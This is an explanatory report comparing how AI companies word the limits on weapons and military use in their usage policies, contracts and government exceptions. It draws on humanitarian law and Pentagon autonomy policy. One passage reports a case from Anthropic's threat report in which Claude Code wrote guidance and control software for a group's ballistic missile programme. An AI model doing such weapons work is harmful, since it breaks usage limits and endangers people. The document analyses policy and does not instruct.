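# Drawing the line between weapons development and permitted defence work in AI use restrictions

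## What use restrictions are and what they have to sort

A use restriction is a rule that an AI model's supplier sets on what people may do with it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, American companies that build some of the most capable models, have all contracted with the United States military, and each has at some point ruled out work on weapons. These companies need to separate weapons development from everything else an armed force does with software, such as paperwork, translation, repair scheduling, intelligence analysis and network defence. Much of this work has little to do with weapons, but some of it can lead directly to a strike.

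The difficulty begins with the product, a general-purpose model, which is an AI system built for no particular task. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train them on vast numbers of books, articles and web pages, as well as code, until they can respond appropriately to almost any written request. The models learn skills that apply across subjects, such as summarising, explaining a procedure or finding the fault in a program.

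Suppose an army asks a model to write a maintenance manual for an armoured vehicle's gearbox, summarise several hundred intercepted messages, and fix a bug in guidance code, the software that steers a missile to its target. Writing the manual takes the same skill as writing one for a tractor. Summarising the messages is similar to summarising a long email thread. Guidance code can contain the same kinds of errors as other software, and some of its mathematics also keeps a civilian drone level in the wind. To make a model unable to debug guidance code, a developer would probably have to make it worse at debugging in general.

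The overlap grows as models improve. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* points out that a model able to direct a team of software agents through a faulty code base can direct the same team to map an insurgent supply chain, and that a working memory large enough for a small library will also hold an intelligence dossier. Military customers already use this breadth. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in American national security agencies. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

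Unlike a firm that makes missile fins, a firm that sells access to a general-purpose model can't tell from the product what it will be used for. It learns the use only when the customer types a request, if at all, so its restriction has to sort permitted uses from prohibited ones.

### Where a limit can sit

An AI developer can limit use in four places. The usage policy is its published set of rules on what customers may do with its model. A contract can tighten, loosen or replace those rules for one customer. Training can make the model refuse certain requests, even if the policy or contract allows them. Monitoring software can check the traffic between customer and model and flag or block what breaks the rules.

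Different people write these four things at different times, so they may not match. The most common mismatch is between policy and contract. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions, which are contract terms that replace parts of the public policy for a chosen government customer. They let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military activity. Someone who read only the public policy would have been wrong about what those agencies could do. The ban on designing or using weapons still applied to them.

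A model's training can also conflict with the contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whichever account of the final text is right, the request makes sense only if a model can refuse uses that the customer's contract permits.

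Monitoring depends on what the company can see. An archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* let the company throttle, suspend or end a customer's access when it learned of a violation, but the company may not learn of one. After an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

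### Three terms from war and law

The weapon lifecycle runs from the first research on a weapon to its disposal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noted in 2006 that a weapon system may stay in the inventory for decades after the military acquires it, so much of the skilled work on a weapon comes after its design is finished.

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Only a small part involves firing. Software can speed up the rest while people still make every decision to shoot.

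International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. It applies to all sides, whoever started the war, and permits much deliberate killing and destruction. A developer that wants to avoid lethal work therefore needs a company limit, a restriction of its own that forbids some uses the law allows.

### From Project Maven to classified networks

The first large public dispute over such a limit concerned a task that looked harmless when described by itself. Under a Pentagon programme called Project Maven, Google built image-recognition software to identify objects in drone footage, such as cars, buildings and people. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in April 2018 that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest, and noted that the military could use the results to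 improve the targeting of drone strikes.

Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reprints much of the letter, which makes an argument that has come back in every later dispute. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees accepted that this ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications", but answered that the military was the customer and that once it had the software, "it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". Both sides were accurate, since Greene was describing the product's function and her staff were describing where it would end up.

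Google did not cancel the project. Trope, a lawyer writing for contractors, thinks it probably could not have, because the usual federal procurement rules, if they applied, required a supplier to keep working until a dispute was resolved. The company later declined to seek follow-on work. It also published a set of AI principles, including a list of applications it would not pursue, on 7 June 2018 (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

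The employees had asked Google to promise never to build "warfare technology", but its pledge was narrower. Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In the same document, it promised to keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the pledge would have covered Maven. Labelling cars in a video does not itself injure anyone, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps a reader allows between the label and a missile strike.

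Among the defence contracts Google won over the next three years, Trope lists one to detect corrosion on Navy vessels by applying machine learning to drone imagery. The engineering has a lot in common with Maven's, because in both projects software finds things of interest in pictures taken by drones, but the things it looks for are different. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the defence contractor Palantir, said in 2019 that Maven had at least forced Silicon Valley to admit that AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

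OpenAI began with a much broader ban. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and named both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that the rewritten page barred users from harming themselves or others, gave developing or using weapons as an example, and left out "military and warfare".

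OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, defended the change by arguing that a principle such as "Don't harm others" is easy to grasp and applies in many settings. He added that the weapons ban still applied to military users. He also cited the company's plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording seemed to exclude that work. This is a fair complaint about blanket bans, because a rule against "military" use depends on who the customer is and so excludes defending a hospital's network if the hospital belongs to the army.

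Critics replied that the new wording looked like a clarification but greatly changed what was allowed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, observed that the emphasis had shifted from safety to compliance with the law, and that developing weapons is lawful to various extents. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the change to open up work on military infrastructure that did not count as weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought that distinction disingenuous, since a weapon works only as part of a larger system that includes command and control. Her objection is a more general form of the Maven letter's argument, and it applies to any rule built around the word "weapon". Applied strictly, it would put nearly all military work back under the ban, including the cyber defence that OpenAI wanted to allow, but it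 does not show that such a rule is useless.

Google dropped its own list on 4 February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, the company argued that AI had become "a general-purpose technology", as pervasive as mobile phones, and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. In place of the list, Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh the risks. The 2018 principles had also called for weighing benefits against risks, but they had set weapons apart as a category. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against a category, whereas a balancing test leaves the judgement to the company. The test does let the company treat a corrosion detector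 and a bomb fuse differently without first defining either.

By then models were already moving onto classified systems, which the military and intelligence agencies use to handle secret information. In late 2024 Anthropic had made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared up to the "secret" level. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, it was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept later sued to obtain the paperwork. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting", and all four contracts mentioned refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity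 and autonomous systems. A single agreement thus covered both work that almost nobody objects to and work that several of the companies had once refused.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform for generative AI, in December 2025. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo to senior officials that the department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduced the memo from a court order. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight firms, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and approved their AI for networks that carry secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The German broadcaster DW quoted the department as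 saying the agreements were for "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among the eight firms because of a dispute over contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An appeals court sided with the Pentagon in that dispute in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The department now has alternatives when a supplier objects to a use. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one model had been a mistake and that his "number one idea" was to get several (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company's limits still decide what that company takes part in, but they have less effect on what the military does.

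### What a drafter has to decide

Whoever drafts a use restriction must make several decisions in order, because each one narrows the next. The first is whether to turn military customers away, serve them under the company's own limits, or allow whatever the law allows. A company that sets its own limits must then define its terms, and "weapon", "harm" and "offensive use" are all hard to define when the product is text and code. After that, the drafter can choose which stages of the weapon lifecycle count as development, and say whether these include a repair or a software upgrade twenty years after the first delivery.

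Next, the drafter has to classify borderline work such as intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and targeting support, which helps people choose, locate, prioritise or approve targets without firing at them. The drafter then has to test the rule on actual requests, which may arrive one at a time with little sign of who is asking or why. Finally, the rule has to go into the contract before anyone signs, because if Trope is right about Maven, a supplier that objects only after signing may have to keep working.

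## How current company policies word the limit

Several AI companies have already made some of these decisions in their published policies. Their rules are easiest to compare part by part. The verb determines which activities a rule covers, so a ban on developing weapons does not necessarily cover buying or firing them. The object is what the activity concerns, such as a weapon, a weapon's software or anything military. Many rules also contain a purpose test, a phrase such as "designed to" that limits the rule to things made for a particular purpose. Exceptions then allow some customers or uses that the rule would otherwise cover.

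A change to any of these parts can determine whether a policy allows a whole line of work. Anthropic, for example, has reworded its weapons clause at least twice since 2024.

### Anthropic's weapons clause from 2024 to 2026

In the policy that took effect on 6 June 2024, Anthropic put weapons under a heading about "illegal or highly regulated weapons or goods", next to controlled drugs and human trafficking. The weapons clause covered designing, producing, modifying, marketing and distributing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials and other "systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life".

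Those verbs covered a weapon from design to sale, but not testing, operating or using it. Read literally, the clause banned writing a brochure for a rifle but not explaining how to shoot it, although a separate ban on facilitating violence would have covered the worst cases.

The purpose test was also ambiguous. If "designed to cause harm" applied only to the "other systems", the clause covered every explosive, including a quarry's blasting charge. If it applied to the whole list, the clause did not cover the blasting charge, and arguably did not cover an interceptor built to destroy incoming missiles either, because those missiles carry no people.

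Anthropic announced the next version on 15 August 2025, and it took effect on 15 September. The announcement, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), covered changes on cyberattacks, political content, law enforcement and high-risk consumer uses, and did not mention weapons. Yet the weapons clause had grown. The wording in force in April 2026 appears in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms. It retained the phrase about harm to human life and added three things:

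- developing "weaponization and delivery processes"
- getting round regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors, the ingredients from which people make them
- synthesising or otherwise developing high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons

The 2024 text already covered weapons of every kind, so naming weapons of mass destruction did not create a new ban. The additions mattered more for the surrounding work. A chemist who makes a precursor has not yet made a weapon, and an engineer who works out how to disperse an agent may never handle it. The longer clause covered both without any need to argue about whether their work counted as developing a weapon.

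Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced the present wording on 8 October 2026, with an effective date of 12 November. The company described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules and linked them to misuse it had seen over the previous year, including weapons development.

*Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes one such case from Anthropic's September threat report. A group in northern Yemen was running three rocket and missile programmes, one of them for a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of human engineers to write the guidance and control software. Claude put an open-source autopilot onto a phone-class flight computer, tuned the control settings and ran a flight simulation. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, each with a separate job such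 as writing code, doing research or reviewing code.

None of those steps involved a warhead, and the autopilot and the computer were both ordinary civilian technology. The older clause arguably covered the work as the design of a weapon or of a delivery process, but a customer could have replied that an autopilot isn't a weapon. The 2026 wording makes that reply much harder, because it names software, components and "retrofitted hardware". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, that once a rule is stated expressly, a customer or a firm's own lawyers can hold the firm to it.

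### What the present clause covers

The core of Anthropic's current clause prohibits designing, developing, testing, modifying or producing a weapon. The revision added testing to the 2024 list and replaced the bans on marketing and distributing weapons with bans on illegally acquiring, selling or transferring them and on evading licensing or export controls. Although the revision otherwise looks stricter, it seems to let a licensed arms dealer get help with sales copy, which the 2024 text prohibited.

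The clause's purpose test has also changed, and now refers to systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". That covers the missile interceptor, which destroys things even if it kills nobody. Unless it counts as a "weapon" outright, a device that causes pain or temporary blindness is less clearly covered, because it fits the old phrase about harm better than the new one.

The most important addition for defence customers is probably "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which implies that a weapons system has other functions too. A warship, for example, has guns, but it also has engines, a galley and a plant that makes fresh water. By naming the weapons functions separately, Anthropic appears to be prohibiting work on the guns but not on the engines or galley. The clause still prohibits modifying "weapons", though, and does not define the word, so someone who regards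 the whole warship as a weapon could conclude that work on its engines is banned too.

A separate item bars customers from developing or operating software or components for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Fire control is the calculation of where and when to shoot, and engagement is the attack itself. The verb "operate" extends the clause to conventional weapons already in service, so a customer who runs Claude inside a gun's aiming system breaks the rule even if another firm built the system years ago.

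The clause also prohibits arming drones, vehicles and other uncrewed or autonomous platforms. This applies whoever made the platform and whatever it was made for, so fitting a weapon to a wholly civilian one is prohibited too.

The strictest wording concerns biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The item prohibits activities ranging from design through acquisition and testing to deployment, including planning a deployment, and does not limit the ban to illegal conduct. A companion item prohibits altering biological or chemical agents to make them deadlier, easier to spread, or harder to detect or treat, whether or not anyone calls the result a weapon.

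This part of the clause is unclear in two places. The list of weapons of mass destruction also includes "explosive or improvised explosive devices", which, read literally, covers artillery shells and aircraft bombs. Since the item covers planning a deployment, it would then cover planning an ordinary air strike. The phrase is listed with nerve agents and dirty bombs, which suggests that it is aimed at terrorism, but the text does not limit it to terrorists. The item also gives enrichment as an example of "weapons-critical technology", and the nuclear power industry enriches uranium too. A civilian fuel supplier would have to rely on the words "weapons-critical" to be exempt.

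The policy's introduction states that the rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", provided that the use complies with them. The 2024 version has no equivalent sentence, and ConductAtlas lists the addition among the changes of November 2026. A missile manufacturer can therefore use Claude for payroll, recruitment adverts or canteen stock control. Because the limit separates tasks within a customer's business, knowing who the customer is gives Anthropic little indication of whether a given task is allowed.

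### Military work under Anthropic's other headings

Anthropic's policy also restricts military uses outside its weapons clause. Its surveillance rules cover battlefield management, which usually means software that shows commanders where forces are and helps coordinate them. The June 2024 version already listed it, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing, as an example of targeting or tracking people without their consent. The 2026 version keeps it there and extends the ban to tracking people's property and analysing previously collected data.

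Anthropic's policy lists battlefield management under its ban on tracking people without their consent rather than under its weapons clause, which changes what a customer has to prove. A live map of enemy soldiers' positions plainly falls under the ban, because the soldiers have not consented to being tracked. A tool that follows only an army's own fuel trucks is also battlefield management in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that it tracks anyone without consent. The fuel tool is allowed if the examples only illustrate the ban on tracking, but not if Anthropic meant to exclude all battlefield management. The placement also matters for contracts, because a government exception that lifted only the weapons clause would leave battlefield management prohibited.

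Three more clauses affect armed forces without mentioning weapons:

- Customers may not find or exploit weaknesses in a computer system without its owner's authorisation. A government's legal power to attack the system makes no difference under that wording, so military hackers would need an exception.
- The section on critical infrastructure prohibits interference with "military bases and related infrastructure". It does not specify whose bases, and so protects an enemy's airfield as well as a friendly one.
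- The ban on facilitating violence covers "any act of violence" against individuals, groups or property, and has no carve-out for lawful combat.

Together, these clauses cover much of the use of conventional arms that the weapons clause leaves out. For example, a staff officer who asks Claude to plan an infantry assault appears to break the rule on violence, even though the request does not involve designing, testing or modifying a weapon.

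Unarmed military machines fall under separate conditions. The 2026 policy added requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, such as a drone flying where people may be present. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and it must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. An army's supply drone could in principle meet these conditions, but it would be harder to use where an enemy was jamming its radio links, because it would have to stop or hold a safe state whenever it lost the connection.

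### How OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek word theirs

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 deal with weapons in a single line, which prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use". The line expressly covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. It applies regardless of purpose and is not limited to illegal conduct. Taken literally, it would bar a defence ministry's purchasing office from using OpenAI's services to draft a tender for rifles, which Anthropic's weapons clause does not prohibit if the purchase is lawful. "Use" is also broader than any verb Anthropic applies to conventional arms in general.

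OpenAI's broad wording does not mention components, software, targeting or drones, so an engineer fixing a bug in guidance code has to work out whether that counts as development. Anthropic's longer clause answers that question but raises others about what its many terms mean.

A separate rule in OpenAI's policies prohibits use for national security or intelligence purposes without the company's review and approval. The rule depends on who is asking and why, whether or not the request involves weapons. It sets no limit on what OpenAI may approve, and it leaves unclear whether approval also lifts the weapons ban. A separate contract settles that question for the Pentagon.

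Google publishes AI principles for its own conduct and a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy for its customers. In 2025, Google removed the list of ruled-out applications from the principles. The December 2024 version of the policy prohibits tracking people without their consent and content that facilitates terrorism, violent extremism or illegal activity, but it has no item on weapons.

For most purposes, Google's test is whether the activity is legal. A state arsenal that designs a lawful bomb breaks none of those items, though a private person who asks for instructions for an illegal one breaks the policy. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Unlike Anthropic's exceptions, these do not depend on the customer being a government.

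Meta's policy for its Llama models has to cover models that people download and run on their own computers. The 2024 version prohibits assisting activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. Its examples include "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to American arms export rules. It also lists guns and illegal weapons, including their development.

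The structure is ambiguous in much the same way as Anthropic's 2024 clause. It could prohibit all military use, or only military use that risks bodily harm, which would let an army use Llama for its payroll. The question soon stopped mattering much for American forces, because Meta announced in November 2024 that US agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors, could use Llama. That permission was separate from the policy, and the later policy for Llama 4 still listed military uses as prohibited.

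DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote the shortest rule. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibits "military use in any way". The rule does not depend on a definition of a weapon and has no purpose test or exception, so it excludes work on an army hospital's staff rota as well as work on a missile. It does not, by itself, exclude a company that makes guns for hunters. Nor does it cover all of DeepSeek's models. R1, released a month later, is under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that puts no limits on use.

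### Exceptions for governments

Since at least June 2024, Anthropic's public policy has contained the same paragraph on government contracts. It allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if the company judges the contract's limits and safeguards to be adequate. The paragraph does not rule out changes to any clause, including the one on biological weapons.

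Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives more detail about how the company meant to use this power. The foreign intelligence exception left in place the bans on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. The page limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on the scale Anthropic uses to match safeguards to a model's dangers. It also describes the weapons ban as covering "the design or use of weapons", although the 2024 weapons clause did not include the verb "use".

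The page lists what Anthropic considers before it grants an exception:

- whether its models suit the proposed task
- what legal authority the agency has
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company
- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI receive

Most of these concern the customer, whereas the public policy depends mainly on the task, not on who is asking. Considering the customer is reasonable, because a written request for intelligence analysis looks much the same whether or not the agency sending it is accountable. But it also means that two governments could request identical work and receive different answers, and that outsiders could not predict either answer from the public text.

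The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that by January 2026 the military's terms permitted much more than the help page describes. The court, ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting, treated these facts as undisputed. The companies through whose platforms the Pentagon used Claude had agreed to a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

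The help page and the military terms may not strictly contradict each other, since an "offensive" operation that a government lawfully orders need not be "malicious". But few readers of the page would have guessed that an exception could extend to hacking foreign networks. The court's account also leaves the status of weapons design unclear, because design is neither among the permitted activities nor one of the two standing prohibitions. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not settle the matter, because it concerns how forces fight, while the public weapons clause of the time was mainly about how people make and acquire weapons.

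The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also described these terms as purely contractual, with Anthropic unable to enforce them technically or see directly how the military uses the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

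The opposite problem arises when an agency has an acceptable purpose but the wrong version of the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and approved users can have the automatic blocks adjusted. The policy lists no such programme for weapons work and allows tailored contracts only for governments, so an arms manufacturer working on its own behalf has no published way to request an exemption.

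### What each text names and leaves out

Companies can revise these texts at short notice, so each row carries the date of the version it describes.

| Text | Activities | Object | Purpose or legality test | Exceptions | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Design, produce, modify, market, distribute | Weapons, explosives, dangerous materials, other harmful systems | Designed to harm or kill people | Government contracts | Testing, operation, weapon software, targeting |
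| Anthropic, September 2025 | Adds synthesis and evasion of controls | Adds delivery processes, precursors, weapons of mass destruction | Same phrase on harm to people | Government contracts | Targeting, fire control, arming of drones |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Design, develop, produce, modify, test; operate weapon software; wider list for weapons of mass destruction | Weapons, weapon functions, software, components, armed platforms | Lethal or destructive force; legality for sales and transfers | Government contracts | Repair, supply, lawful arms sales |
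| OpenAI usage policies, October 2025 | Develop, procure, use | Weapons, including conventional ones | None | Company approval for national security purposes; effect on the weapons ban unclear | Software, components, targeting, repair |
| Google AI principles, February 2025 | None specific to weapons | None specific to weapons | International law, human rights, benefits against risks | None listed | Weapons as a category |
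| Google prohibited-use policy, December 2024 | Generate or distribute content | Illegal activity, violent extremism, tracking without consent | Mainly legality | Education, science, art, documentary work, public benefit | Weapons, military use |
| Meta's Llama policy, 2024 | Engage in, promote, assist | Military, warfare, espionage, guns and illegal weapons | Risk of death or bodily harm | US agencies and contractors, by separate announcement | Targeting, military support work |
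| DeepSeek V3 licence, December 2024 | Use | Anything military | None | None | Weapons for civilian buyers |

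## Choosing the standard: no military use, company limits, or any lawful use

Before a supplier defines a weapon, it must choose one of three standards. It can refuse all military use, as DeepSeek does in the licence for its V3 model. It can work for armed forces but forbid some lawful uses, as Anthropic does. Or it can accept a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the customer use the model for any purpose the law allows. The Pentagon has demanded such terms since January 2026.

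A lawful-use clause is only as strict as the law itself, and the case for company limits depends largely on what the law doesn't cover. Anyone drafting a policy therefore needs to know roughly what the law requires, even if the company ends up refusing military work.

### What humanitarian law requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law govern most attacks. States wrote them into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts versions of all three rules as customary law, which binds states because of their settled practice.

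The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilian objects can become military objectives, as a bridge does if the enemy moves supplies across it and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

The rule of proportionality protects civilians near a legitimate target. It prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is excessive for the target.

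The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

Article 36 of the protocol imposes a separate duty that applies long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In this check, called a weapons review, the reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects.

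Article 36 does not bind the United States, which never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons under its own policy since 1974. In every country, the state reviews its own weapons. The protocol does not set up an inspector to check those reviews, and few governments publish the results.

### Where the law stops

An "any lawful use" standard permits work on most weapons. Rifles, artillery, armed drones and ballistic missiles are lawful to develop, and humanitarian law mainly regulates how fighters use them. Treaties ban a few kinds of weapon outright, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. Germany, for example, has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. If a supplier sold both countries a model under this standard, the terms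 would allow American engineers, but not German ones, to design a cluster bomb with it.

Humanitarian law also has far fewer rules for suppliers than for states and fighters. A supplier's staff can commit a crime by knowingly helping with a war crime. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals to make mustard gas. Van Anraat knew what he was selling and had a good idea what it was for, but an AI company whose model runs on a classified network may not know what users asked the model to do or what resulted.

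No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. As of March 2026, states had not agreed on a definition of them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The general rules still apply, so a commander who launches such a weapon at a village breaks the law, as they would by shelling it.

Governments took a small step towards a specific rule on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate"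 a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a text, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. A company that wants a rule on autonomous weapons before 2028 will almost certainly have to take it from national policy or write its own.

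### What the Pentagon's own directive adds

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets national policy for the design, testing and use of weapons that can select targets themselves. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

That phrase requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch by studying the area, choosing the weapon, and limiting where and for how long it may search for targets. It does not require a person to approve every shot, although many people read it that way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no formal definition. The American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level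 of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

The directive is more specific about engineering. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

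An autonomous weapon generally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. There are several exemptions from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- weapons that an operator supervises while they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles
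- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does

The directive as a whole does not apply to cyber tools, mines or unarmed machines.

The directive is therefore strict about procedure but permissive about outcomes. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had noted of the 2012 version that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the reviews work. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a spokesperson would not discuss the process for any particular weapon.

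The directive's text may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one available to drafters.

### The case for refusing military work

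A supplier can apply a ban on all military use before the first request, which is a practical advantage over every narrower rule. It needs to know only who the customer is, which a sales team can usually find out, and not what an officer will type into a classified system two years later. Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in the school strike in Iran. A company that finds such uncertainty intolerable can avoid it only by refusing all military work.

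Lucy Suchman and the Project Maven protesters made the moral argument that a supplier who helps keep a missile unit fuelled and paid helps it fire missiles, even if the contract excludes the missiles themselves.

A company that signs a contract in peacetime also can't know which wars its model will be used in. A narrow ban on weapons design doesn't prevent its use in a war of aggression, and neither does a promise to obey the laws of war. Humanitarian law binds both sides alike, so a soldier can obey every rule of distinction and proportionality in such a war.

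Governments may even find a complete refusal the easiest restriction to accept, because a company that stays out of military systems has no veto over their use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agreed that a company may "decline its business" with the government, but objected to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

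A ban on all military use mostly blocks harmless work, such as hospital rotas and network defence. The drafter also still has to decide whether "military" includes a coast guard, an armed police force, a spy agency, or a university laboratory with a defence grant.

Refusing to help either side in a war doesn't affect them equally. Amodei argues that partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine are vital to the defence of democracy. Anyone who agrees will find it hard to call a refusal to help Ukraine neutral. A total ban suits a company that objects to taking part in war, or one that cannot vet its customers' work at all. A company that objects only to building weapons would give up a great deal of work it finds acceptable, just to avoid having to separate weapons development from other defence work.

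### The case for any lawful use

In its January memo, the Department of War (2026) called for models free of usage limits on lawful military work and told its acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). Defense One (2026) explained that under such language, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one because a machine is involved.

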